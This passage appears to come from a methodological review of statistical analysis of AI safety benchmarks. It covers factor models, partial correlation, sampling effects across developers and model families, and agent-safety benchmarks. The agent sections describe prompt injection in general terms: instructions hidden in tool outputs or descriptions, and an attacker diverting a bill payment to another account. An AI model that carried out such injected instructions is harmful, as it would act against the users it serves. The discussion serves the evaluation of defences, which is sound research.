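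WMDP correlates negatively with reasoning because models score higher on it when they lack dangerous knowledge or refuse to provide it. This agrees with the correlation of −0.89 that Ren and colleagues found in a different sample of models. XSTest correlates almost equally with both dimensions, which is unsurprising because it contains both harmless and harmful prompts. ToxiGen correlates only weakly with either, probably because it is fairly saturated, with an average score of 92%.

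In the same fit, Ai2 found that HarmBench's standard and contextual items aligned with safety, while its copyright items leaned towards general reasoning. This supports Stewart and colleagues' conclusion that the copyright items differ from the others. They attributed the difference to memorisation, which predicts that stronger models will reproduce more protected text and so fail more of these items. A negative link between reasoning and performance on the copyright items would therefore support their explanation, and a positive link would count against it.

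"Resistance to harmful requests" would be a more precise label for the safety dimension. The six benchmarks that correlate with it at 0.84 or more all test responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks, while the bias and dangerous-knowledge tests hardly correlate with it. The high correlations are also partly automatic, because Ai2 correlated HarmBench's scores with safety positions that HarmBench's own items had helped determine. Estimating the positions without the benchmark being compared would avoid this.

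### How far to trust the two dimensions

When Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch, the same two dimensions appeared each time. Multidimensional fits often fail this check. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports fits with two and three dimensions on 15 smaller benchmarks. It uses R̂, a statistic that should be close to 1 if several runs of the same estimation agree. With two dimensions, the largest R̂ was 1.02 on one benchmark and between 1.48 and 2.24 on the other fourteen. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because two runs can find the same solution with the axes rotated differently, but the individual item estimates can't be used as they stand.

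Ai2's repeated runs test the fitting procedure on the same 100 models, so they can't show whether the dimensions would appear in a new sample of models. All 100 have open weights and were released by March 2025. Ai2 acknowledges that newer models may behave differently and that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. The suite has six reasoning benchmarks and at least six tests of harmful requests, so one dimension for each category was the most likely result. Although the fit didn't need labels, people had already used those two categories to choose the tests.

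Ai2 also tested the fit on held-out answers. It predicted 79% of them correctly, compared with 70% for a simple rule that predicts each answer from the model's overall score on the benchmark. That rule ignores the difficulty of each question. If every model passed the same 70 questions out of 100 and failed the other 30, the rule would be right 70% of the time, while a one-dimensional fit with item difficulties could be right every time. The gain of nine percentage points is therefore evidence for modelling individual items, but not necessarily for a second dimension. Comparing one- and two-dimensional fits on the same held-out answers would test whether the second dimension helps. Ai2 also found that the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on randomly chosen held-out items.

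### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how strongly two tests agree among models of the same capability. The analyst predicts each test from the capability score with a straight line, then correlates what is left over. If the tests correlate with each other at r₁₂ and with capability at r₁c and r₂c, the result is

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √[(1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²)]

Suppose two truthfulness tests correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.80 with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.17, so capability accounts for nearly all of their correlation. If two refusal tests correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.30 with capability, their partial correlation is 0.84, almost unchanged. An analyst can calculate this for every pair of safety tests and run a factor analysis on the resulting matrix.

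The method assumes that the capability score is free of measurement error. Measurement error leaves some capability variance in the safety scores, which can look like a safety dimension. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.64 only because each has a true correlation of 0.80 with capability. If capability is measured perfectly, their partial correlation is 0. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.80, each test's observed correlation with it falls to 0.72, and the partial correlation is 0.26. Using many capability benchmarks helps, provided they cover the abilities needed for the safety tests. A score built from mathematics tests might miss the reading comprehension needed for BBQ.

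### Bifactor models

A bifactor model has one general factor that affects every test and several specific factors that each affect only one group of tests:

score = g × general factor + s × specific factor + unique part

The specific factors are uncorrelated with the general one by assumption. This method doesn't need a perfect capability score because the unique part absorbs measurement error. *AI Cartography* (2026) fits this structure to individual benchmark items with a 2PL, giving each item one discrimination on a general factor and another on a factor specific to its benchmark. The specific factor captures anything else the benchmark's items share, including a judge's habits, so it may not measure the ability or tendency the benchmark is named for.

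The general factor represents whatever all the tests share, which isn't necessarily capability. One solution is to include several capability tests and let them load only on the general factor, which fixes its meaning. Each specific factor also needs at least three tests, or some extra assumption, for the same reason that two benchmarks weren't enough to determine the truthfulness loadings.

Scores alone can't show that the variance safety tests share with capability tests comes from capability. Suppose reasoning tests load at 0.90 on a capability factor, refusal tests load at 0.90 on a refusal factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.33. A bifactor model can describe the same data by giving refusal tests a loading of 0.30 on capability and 0.85 on a refusal factor that is uncorrelated with it. In both models, two refusal tests correlate at 0.81, and a refusal test correlates with a reasoning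 test at 0.27. The bifactor model attributes all of the overlap to capability, while the correlated-factor model leaves its cause open.

### Estimating both dimensions together

Joint estimation, as in BenchMIRT, gives each model a position on both dimensions without subtracting one from the other. Readers can then see when one model is both more capable and safer than another, which a single adjusted score would not show. If the dimensions are allowed to correlate, the analyst doesn't have to assign the variance they share to one of them in advance. In Ai2's results, MMLU-Pro correlates at 0.97 with one dimension and 0.21 with the other, which implies that the correlation between models' estimated positions on the two dimensions is between −0.03 and 0.44.

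The method needs many models and enough tests of both safety and capability. It also requires researchers to choose the axes, since rotated axes would fit the data equally well. The usual compensatory equation, which lets strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another, is also doubtful here, because understanding a dangerous request perfectly doesn't make a model refuse it.

| Method | What it needs | Where overlap between capability and safety goes |
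|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | An accurate capability score | To capability |
| Bifactor model | Capability tests, and at least three tests per specific factor | To the general factor |
| Joint estimation | Many models and both kinds of test | Depends on the axes and on whether they may correlate |

Partial correlation suits a quick check of one or two benchmarks. For a larger study with a clear hypothesis, a bifactor model handles measurement error better. Joint estimation with correlated dimensions seems the safest default for describing AI models, since it requires the fewest assumptions about why capability and safety are correlated.

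### When removing capability removes safety

Some safety depends on capability. A model can't refuse a disguised request for a weapon if it doesn't recognise the disguise, and it can't correct a false medical claim without the relevant medical knowledge. Adjusting a safety score for capability removes this part of safety from the score.

Suppose that the models in a sample give safe replies 50% of the time on average, and that a model's expected share of safe replies rises by 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of capability.

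| Model | Capability (standard deviations from the mean) | Safe replies predicted from capability | Actual safe replies | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | +2 | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| N | −1 | 40% | 50% | +10 |

Model N has the better adjusted score but gives twice as many unsafe replies. The adjusted score helps a researcher see which developer did more for safety than the model's capability would predict. A hospital choosing one of these models for patients to use should look at the actual replies.

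Regressing safety scores on capability can mislead if the developers of the strongest models also do the most safety training. The regression would then attribute to capability some of the improvement that the training produced, and so underestimate what those developers achieved. Separating the two effects requires models with similar capability but different amounts of safety training, ideally versions of one model before and after the training. Adding more models in which capability and safety training rise together wouldn't fix the problem.

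Adjusting for capability can make a hazardous model look safe when the benchmark measures dangerous knowledge. A strong model that answers 70% of WMDP's questions correctly when its capability predicts 75% looks safer than expected. A weak model that answers 40% when its capability predicts 35% looks more dangerous than expected, even though the strong model knows far more that could help someone build a weapon.

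## How the choice of models changes the dimensions

A latent dimension describes how the models in one table of results differ, so the same tests can yield different dimensions for a different set of models. Some of this variation is due to chance, and some depends on which developers and model generations the analyst included.

### Chance in small samples

Fisher's method estimates how much a sample correlation is likely to differ from the true one. It converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With 18 models and a true correlation of 0, about 95% of samples would give a z within ±1.96/√15 = ±0.51, which corresponds to a sample correlation between −0.47 and 0.47.

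| Models | 95% range if the true correlation is 0 | 95% range if it is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −0.11 to 0.95 |
| 18 | −0.47 to 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.88 |
| 134 | −0.17 to 0.17 | 0.60 to 0.78 |

The ranges assume that the models are independent. Eight tests have 28 correlations between them, so even if the tests were all unrelated, one or two correlations would probably fall outside the range. With seven models, a correlation outside the range is stronger than 0.75, which is easy to mistake for evidence of a shared dimension.

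A single unusual model can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between model size and score on one task across 11 models. Removing one small, older model changed the correlation to −0.31. One outlier matters much less in a larger sample. If two tests are uncorrelated among ten models and an eleventh scores four standard deviations above their mean on both, the correlation rises to 0.59. In a sample of 134 models, the same outlier raises it to only 0.11.

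### Narrowing or widening the range of models

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.70 across a broad sample, and an analyst then keeps only models with similar scores on the first test. If the straight-line relationship and the scatter around it stay the same, the new correlation is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where u is the new standard deviation on the first test divided by the old one. Halving the spread (u = 0.5) turns 0.70 into 0.44. In the broad sample, the first test accounts for 49% of the variance in the second. Halving the spread cuts that part to a quarter of its size, about 12 points, while the other 51 points remain. The first test now accounts for 12 of 63 points, or 19%, and the square root of 0.19 is 0.44. This effect is separate from the loss of reliability in a narrow sample, since it would occur even if neither test contained any noise.

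Adding very weak or very old models strengthens correlations by widening the spread of scores. Doubling the spread raises a correlation of 0.70 to 0.89. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models that varied enormously in size, so a buyer comparing five frontier models may find much weaker relationships than they did.

Restricting the range can also hide a dimension. In the four-test example used earlier to explain principal components, readiness to refuse had an eigenvalue of 2.47. Halving the models' spread on the underlying refusal factor lowers the correlation between the two refusal tests from 0.8 to 0.5 and the eigenvalue to 1.84. With 18 models, the rough noise limit for four tests is 2.2, so the dimension would stand out from noise in the broad sample but perhaps not in the narrow one.

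Choosing models by their average score can create a dimension. If scores on two tests are unrelated and normally distributed, and the analyst keeps only the half of the models with the higher averages, the scores correlate at −0.47 among the remaining models. This happens because a model that did badly on one test is kept only if it did well on the other. An apparent trade-off among the top half of a leaderboard may therefore come from how the models were selected.

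### Differences between developers

Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of models from two developers. Within each developer's models, two tests are unrelated, but the second developer's average is two standard deviations higher on both. Each test then has one unit of variance within developers and one unit between them. The tests share only the unit between developers, so their correlation is 1/2 = 0.5. More generally, if the tests correlate at w within each developer and the averages differ by d standard deviations on both tests:

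r = (w + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

The correlation also depends on each developer's share of the models. If the second developer supplied 10% of the models, the correlation would be 0.26 instead of 0.5.

A dimension of this kind can help someone choose between those two developers. But it reflects a difference between only two companies, however many models each has released, so it is no reason to expect a third developer's models to do well on both tests or badly on both. It also can't help rank models from the same developer.

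### The "Claudiness" component

The choice of models may have affected the dimensions found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a study of capability benchmarks by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best score across reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing, so it estimated each one from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight.

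The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, so Epoch AI called it general capability. The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

| Benchmark | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | 0.37 |
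| OSWorld | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| VPCT | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | −0.35 |

The analyst first took these weights to describe models that are good at agentic tasks (where a model takes actions, for example on a computer) but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague who saw the same results said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which supports the idea that the component separates models by developer. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so this one could just as well be named after OpenAI.

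The method for estimating missing scores may have strengthened the pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model may often be other Claude models, in which case the estimates would make Anthropic's models look more alike than they are. That could determine whether a borderline component is kept.

Epoch AI used the result to compare two explanations for why general capability dominates. One underlying ability might drive performance on many tasks, or developers might be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence that developers were improving unrelated abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

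Differences in how much developers train for safety can also make separate safety traits correlate. An analyst can't tell this from the names of the tests, so one who names a second safety factor should also look at which models score highest and lowest on it. If the highest or lowest scores all belong to one developer's models, the analyst can subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and repeat the analysis. If the factor disappears, it describes differences between developers, but if it remains, it also describes differences among models from the same developer, which is better evidence of a general trait.

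### Fine-tunes, size variants and copies

Models can also be related through shared weights or training data. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tunes, merges or compressed versions of a few base models. *AI Cartography*, which analysed more than 4,000 entries, calls this pseudo-replication and warns that it makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the structure towards the largest model families.

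*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models also agreed more if they shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models agreed more too, so a sample of frontier models may contain less independent information than a mixed sample of the same size.

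A simple formula shows what related models do to a correlation. Suppose n models fall into unrelated families of m models each, and members of a family correlate at ρ₁ on one test and ρ₂ on another. If the two tests are really unrelated, their sample correlation will vary about as much as it would with this many independent models:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

With 134 models in families of four and both family correlations at 0.8, the effective number of models is 134 / 2.92 = 46. When the true correlation is 0, the 95% range for the estimated correlation widens from ±0.17 to ±0.29. Adding new families would help much more than adding variants to existing ones, because even with hundreds of models in each of the roughly 33 families, the effective number would never exceed about 52.

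How similar two related models look depends on how their scores are calculated. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied five fine-tunes of one small Qwen model on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. They measured how closely two fine-tunes' results rose and fell together as the choice of questions changed. The correlation was 0.90 when all the questions were pooled, but 0.46 when the two benchmark scores were averaged.

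The difference arises because MMLU has 14,042 questions and GSM8K has 1,319. MMLU makes up most of the pooled questions, and the fine-tunes' results on it correlated at 0.94. But a score based on fewer questions is noisier, so GSM8K contributed 91% of the noise in the average, and results on it correlated at 0.40. These correlations measure how much the fine-tunes share the luck of which questions were chosen, so they can't serve as ρ₁ and ρ₂ in the formula above. They do show that an analyst should measure the similarity of related models on the same scores that enter the factor analysis.

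Yang and Chen considered developers who test several private variants and publish the best. They calculated that choosing the best of 27 related variants requires the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the variants are correlated.

Linguists face a similar problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that estimates one correlation between language families and another among languages within a family. This model fitted the data far better than one that treated every language as independent. However, the estimated correlation within families was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98, so the data barely constrained it. An analysis of AI models could have the same difficulty, since many developers have only one or two models in a table.

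*AI Cartography* handles dependence similarly, by giving each contributor (roughly, whoever submitted the model) its own effect. Contributors accounted for 8.6% of the variance in scores and architecture for 4.2%. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for another 43.1%, but these don't affect correlations between benchmarks. Contributors account for 15% of the remaining 56.9%. Because a contributor's effect is the same on every benchmark, it would by itself make any two benchmarks correlate at about 0.15.

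### New generations of models

When a new generation of models saturates a test, the range of scores shrinks. If the standard deviation on a refusal test falls from 15 points among older models to 1.5 among newer ones, the formula for range restriction turns a correlation of 0.70 into 0.10. The dimension would seem to disappear among the newer models, although the test might still separate the older ones well.

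Changes in training between model generations can hide or reverse a correlation when the generations are pooled. Suppose refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones correlate at −0.7 within each of two generations, but the newer generation's average is two within-generation standard deviations higher on both. With equal numbers of models from each, the formula for two developers gives a pooled correlation of (−0.7 + 1) / 2 = 0.15. An analyst who saw only this figure would conclude that the trade-off had disappeared, although it is equally strong within each generation.

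The correlation between two measures can also differ between groups of models. Ren and colleagues found that capability correlated positively with scores on the ambiguous BBQ questions among base models, but negatively among chat models. An analyst can look for such changes by running the analysis separately on each generation, provided each includes enough models.

### The sample behind the three safety factors

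The 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came from 36 developers. Alibaba developed 36 of the models, Mistral 19 and OpenAI 17, together 37.5% of the sample. Google had 16, Z.ai 12, and Meta and DeepSeek 11 each, while eleven developers had only one. The participation ratio (Σn)² / Σn² of these counts is 13, so the sample is about as concentrated as one with 13 equally represented developers.

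Some rows are very closely related. GPT-4o mini appears under both its general name and a dated one. In a repeat test of 16 endpoints, these two entries disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, less than either disagreed with itself between runs, so they probably used the same weights. The 134 models in the factor analysis also include 41 pairs that a 40-item test couldn't tell apart on any benchmark. In 24 of those pairs, both models came from the same developer, compared with only about 7% of all possible pairs in the full list.

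The sample covers several generations, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it leaves out many flagship models. OpenAI's newest entries include small versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 but not the full ones, and Anthropic's newest are from the Claude 4.5 generation. One of Meta's entries, Llama Guard 4, is a classifier designed to label text as safe or unsafe, so its replies may differ from those of all the other models.

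Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report a factor analysis that leaves out any developer's models, and their split-half and cross-validation checks didn't keep each developer's models in the same half or fold. The paper gives the developers for the full 192 models but not for the 134 in the factor analysis, so each developer's share of the final sample is unclear.

A rough calculation suggests that Alibaba's models alone are unlikely to explain the weakest factors. The calculation assumes that AdvBench and Health-ORSC scores are unrelated among Alibaba's models and among the other models. If Alibaba supplied 19% of the sample, its models' average scores would have to differ from the others' by 3.0 standard deviations on both tests to produce the observed correlation of 0.58. If all 36 of its models were among the 134, the gap would still have to be 2.6 standard deviations.

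Smaller differences among many developers are a more plausible cause. A correlation of 0.58 would arise if 58% of the variance on each test lay between developers and the developers' averages on the two tests were perfectly correlated. This explanation could overlap with the string-matching explanation for the contextual harm factor, because models from the same developer often refuse requests in similar words.

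### Four stability tests

Bootstrapping over models is the mildest check. The analyst draws a new sample of 134 rows from the 134 in the table, allowing repeats, fits the factors again, and repeats this many times. If a test's loading ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 across the samples, the factor is poorly determined. But ordinary bootstrapping keeps roughly the same mix of developers each time. If Alibaba's share of the table matched its share of the full list, almost no sample would leave it out. If the analyst instead drew whole developers from a list of 36, each developer would be missing from about 36% of the samples.

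Leaving out one developer at a time is more demanding and easier to interpret. If a factor disappears without Mistral's models, readers know what it depended on. The analyst should also remove equally large random groups of models for comparison, because losing 36 rows adds noise whoever made them. Removing a developer doesn't always remove its influence. Without Meta's 11 models, the full list would still contain five models from DeepSeek, Nous Research and NVIDIA with "Llama" in their names, so deleting by base model is a useful further check. (The next section covers developer deletions on agent benchmarks.)

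Splitting the sample by release date, or into open-weight and closed models, tests whether a dimension appears in two different populations. It also makes the estimates less precise. With 67 independent models in each group, the correlation between two unrelated tests could differ by about 0.35 between the groups by chance alone. An open-closed split also largely separates developers, so a difference between the groups may reflect the developers rather than whether the weights are public. A split by date is closer to how people use the results, since they want to apply dimensions found in older models to newer ones.

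The strictest test is to repeat the fit on models released after the original analysis. Before collecting any scores, the analyst writes down the number of factors, which tests belong to each, and roughly how large the loadings should be. A confirmatory fit can then show whether the old structure describes the new models, and an exploratory fit can show whether the new data lead to the same structure. The prompts, settings and judges must stay the same, or a change in scoring could look like a change in the models. Even then, a dimension may not reappear because the new models have saturated the benchmarks, so the analyst should check the spread of scores before concluding that the dimension was never real.

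### Comparing two sets of loadings

All four tests require a way to decide whether two factors are the same. Software may return factors in a different order, with reversed signs or on different axes, even when the fits are equivalent. Procrustes alignment corrects for this by finding the rotation T of one table of loadings, B, that minimises the sum of the squared differences between BT and the other table, A.

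Tucker's congruence coefficient then compares a factor's loadings in the two samples, a and b:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

A congruence of 1 means the loadings are proportional. By a common convention, values of at least 0.95 indicate the same factor and values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity. In the earlier rotation example, the general safety axis had loadings of 0.60 on all four tests, while the refusal axis had loadings of 0.85, 0.85, 0 and 0. Their congruence is 0.71 before alignment and 1 after it, although both axes came from equivalent solutions.

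The congruence coefficient compares the pattern of loadings and ignores their overall size. In the four-test example, halving the models' spread on the refusal factor shrank the loadings from 0.89, 0.89 and −0.78 to 0.71, 0.71 and −0.53, but the congruence between the two sets is still above 0.99. The coefficient is therefore useful for comparing samples with different ranges, but it can also be high for a factor that has become too weak to matter.

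The coefficient can also be high when the patterns differ, particularly if all the loadings are positive. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 have a congruence of 0.69 with the same loadings in reverse order. The problem is worse for factors with only two tests, because loadings of 0.90 and 0.56 fit as well as loadings of 0.56 and 0.90, and the congruence between those two solutions is 0.90. A high coefficient would therefore be weak evidence that the truthfulness or contextual harm factor had stayed the same. Procrustes alignment adds to the problem because it finds the best match between solutions, so analysts should compare the result with the congruence they get after shuffling the test names.

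Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report one congruence coefficient, 1.000, from comparing their software's results with another package's on artificial data. This agreement supports their calculations but doesn't show whether the factors would appear in other models.

### Measurement invariance

Two groups of models can have similar loadings and still not be comparable. Measurement invariance means that a test relates to the latent dimension in the same way in each group. For raw scores, the relationship is

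score = intercept + slope × factor + unique part

Psychometricians usually test for invariance in stages, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must match across groups | What analysts can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests belong to which factors | The general structure |
| Metric | The slopes | The spread of models on a factor, and its relations with other measures |
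| Scalar | The intercepts | The groups' average positions on a factor |

Suppose a refusal score rises by 12 points for each standard deviation of strictness in both open and closed models. The closed models' providers also run a filter that blocks some harmful requests, which adds 8 points to these models' scores at every level of strictness. The two groups then have the same slope but different intercepts, so an analyst who assumed scalar invariance and used only this test would overestimate the closed models' strictness by 8 / 12 = 0.67 standard deviations. The same problem in a single item is called differential item functioning, which Stewart and colleagues looked for in HarmBench.

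The slopes also help distinguish restricted range from a real change in what a test measures. Halving the spread of models on the first test reduced the correlation from 0.70 to 0.44, but a one-point difference on that test still predicted the same difference on the second test as before. Analysts testing invariance therefore compare slopes on the original scale rather than standardised loadings.

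*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) argues that models with different architectures, training data and fine-tuning may differ in ways that resemble the cultural differences psychologists face when they adapt a test for another country. The paper also says that language-model research has largely not examined the assumption that models share the same structure.

The assumption can fail badly for questionnaires designed for humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues that gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points on the response scale. The five-factor structure found in humans didn't appear, and the fit was poor even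 where the usual measure of internal consistency was acceptable. Safety benchmarks don't rely on models' descriptions of themselves, so they may avoid this problem, but consistent answers wouldn't prove that a benchmark measures the same thing in every group of models.

With 134 models, a test of invariance has little power. Two groups of 67 could have noticeably different slopes without the difference reaching statistical significance, and 36 developers are far too many to compare separately. If one benchmark behaves differently across groups, an analyst can sometimes let its slope and intercept vary and use the other benchmarks to compare the groups. That would leave refusal strictness with three of its four benchmarks, but truthfulness and contextual harm with only one each and no second benchmark to check it against.

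## Agent-safety benchmarks and the search for a common dimension

The safety benchmarks in the previous sections score what a model writes. A model working as an agent also acts, for example by reading emails, running commands or making payments through software tools. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) counted 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. If these benchmarks shared one strong dimension, a developer choosing a model for an agent could use any one of them. Two 2026 studies ran several of these benchmarks on the same models, but one covered only 18 models and the other 12.

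### How acting changes the scores

Each item in an agent benchmark is a whole session, in which the model may call tools many times. A session takes more computing than a single reply and can fail in more ways. The simulated environments also need work. According to NIST, the US standards agency, technical staff at its AI center spent several days improving one benchmark, AgentDojo, by fixing bugs in its scenarios and adding tasks such as automated phishing.

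AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a public version of the benchmark, describes a suite in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants it to send money to another account. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) placed the same injected text in either a tool's output or the tool's description, and found that a model's robustness in one place doesn't carry over to the other.

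An incompetent agent can look safe, which is a bigger problem for finding a safety dimension. AgentHarm, for example, gives agents harmful multi-step tasks and measures what share of each task's grading criteria they meet. The safety score is one minus the average share, so a failed attempt counts as safe, just like a refusal. The two invented models below get the same safety score.

| Model | Harmful tasks attempted | Criteria met per attempt | Safety score |
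|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 100% | 0.60 |
| S | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

Model S attempts harmful tasks twice as often. If its developer improved its tool use until it completed every task it attempted, its safety score would fall to 0.20, even though it would attempt harmful tasks no more often than before.

*ToolHazard* (2026) reports this effect in a prompt-injection test. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was less affected by the attacks than stronger models because it was worse at following instructions of any kind. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of agents that perform equally well on ordinary tasks, but 24 of the 40 benchmarks they reviewed report only safety.

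### Four benchmarks and 22 models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent-safety score can substitute for another. They used the official code to run four benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers, including six OpenAI models. All the models were released in 2024 or 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What counts as safe | Items | Models with scores |
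|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Judges stored records of agents' actions | Telling unsafe records from benign ones | 571 | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Acts on tool results containing injected instructions | Not following those instructions | 300 | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful multi-step tasks | Completing little of them | 44 | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Works in a simulated Slack workspace containing injections | Not carrying out the attacker's goal | 100 | 5 |

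Eighteen models had scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. AgentDojo had only five scores, too few for any comparison. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, then standardised the two results and averaged them into a knowledge score.

A model's score may be based on only part of a benchmark. On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid output for 116 of the 300 items. Its official score is 32%, the share of those valid outputs in which it resisted the attack. Counting the invalid outputs as successful attacks would lower the score to 12%, and counting them as safe would raise it to 74%. Models with higher knowledge scores tended to give a larger share of valid outputs (a correlation of 0.55), so the invalid outputs came mostly from weaker models.

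Wang and colleagues ran each model once on each benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore describe all their analyses as exploratory.

### Always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge is the only one of the four benchmarks in which the model judges actions instead of taking them. Its official metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

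F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 301 / 571 = 0.527, so its F1 would be 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five distinguished unsafe records from benign ones to some degree.

F1 can also give very different models the same score. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified only 4% of the benign records. Its other published figures imply that it caught nearly every unsafe record, which gives an F1 of about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly identified 97% of the benign records but caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, distinguishes the models, with 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for o3-mini.

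How closely R-Judge scores track general capability also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with R-Judge F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but at only 0.16 with specificity, the share of benign records that a model judges benign. An analyst could therefore use the same verdicts to place R-Judge on a capability dimension or to leave it off.

Wang and colleagues used specificity to compare benchmarks. This measure avoids most of the overlap with knowledge but creates the opposite loophole, because a model that called every record benign would get a perfect score of 1.

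### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of 0.02. The correlation among the first seven models was −0.64, which suggested that models that refused more harmful tasks also flagged more harmless records as unsafe.

If the two tests were unrelated, a correlation of 0.64 or stronger, positive or negative, would appear among seven models about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues also drew random groups of seven from their 18 models and found correlations of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, in a quarter of the groups.

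| Pair | Models | Rank correlation | Range with one developer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | 0.02 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

A recalculation from the published scores shows that the 0.39 comes from leaving out Meta's models. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have the two lowest specificities among the 18 models but rank first and third on AgentHarm. Llama-3.1-8B may have done well on AgentHarm because it refused the tasks or because it couldn't carry them out. Its many invalid outputs on InjecAgent make inability plausible, but its tendency to label everything unsafe also fits refusal.

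The choice of items is unlikely to explain the weak correlations. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves, the halves ranked the models almost identically, with estimated reliabilities of at least 0.96. These reliabilities don't reflect variation between runs, because each model ran only once.

### One component or none

Wang and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the 18 models' scores on five measures: R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent, AgentHarm, MMLU and GPQA. In a parallel analysis, the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue from random data was 2.18, equivalent to 43.6% of the variance.

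| Correlation used | Share explained by first component | Eigenvalue | Above 2.18? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 48.7% | 2.44 | Yes |
| Rank | 40.8% | 2.04 | No |

An analyst would therefore keep one component with Pearson correlations but none with rank correlations. Wang and colleagues give the rank result as their reason for making no claim about a latent dimension.

Meta's three Llama models probably explain much of the difference. They scored far below most others on both R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, and Pearson correlation gives such distances more weight. The Pearson correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published scores, is 0.62 across all 18 models and −0.05 without the Llamas. Much of the apparent link between recognising benign records and resisting injections therefore comes from one developer's models.

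The component would be a poor safety dimension even if it were statistically secure. Two of the five tests it is based on measure knowledge, and their loadings have the same sign as those of R-Judge and InjecAgent. AgentHarm's loading has the opposite sign, at 0.33, so the component accounts for only 11% of its variance (0.33²). When Wang and colleagues left out Meta's models, AgentHarm's loading moved to −0.10, which matches the other tests in sign but is close to zero. Leaving out any one of the other seven developers didn't change its sign.

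### What 18 models can rule out

A factor may exist even though the analysis didn't find one. If a factor had a loading of 0.5 on all five columns, every pair of columns would correlate at 0.25, and the true eigenvalue would be 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.0. That is below the threshold of 2.18, so an analysis of 18 models would often miss the factor.

The choice of tests also limits what the analysis could find. Models may differ consistently in their resistance to prompt injection, but detecting a factor for this would take at least two injection tests. AgentDojo had too few scores to include, which left only InjecAgent, so the analysis could not have detected such a factor.

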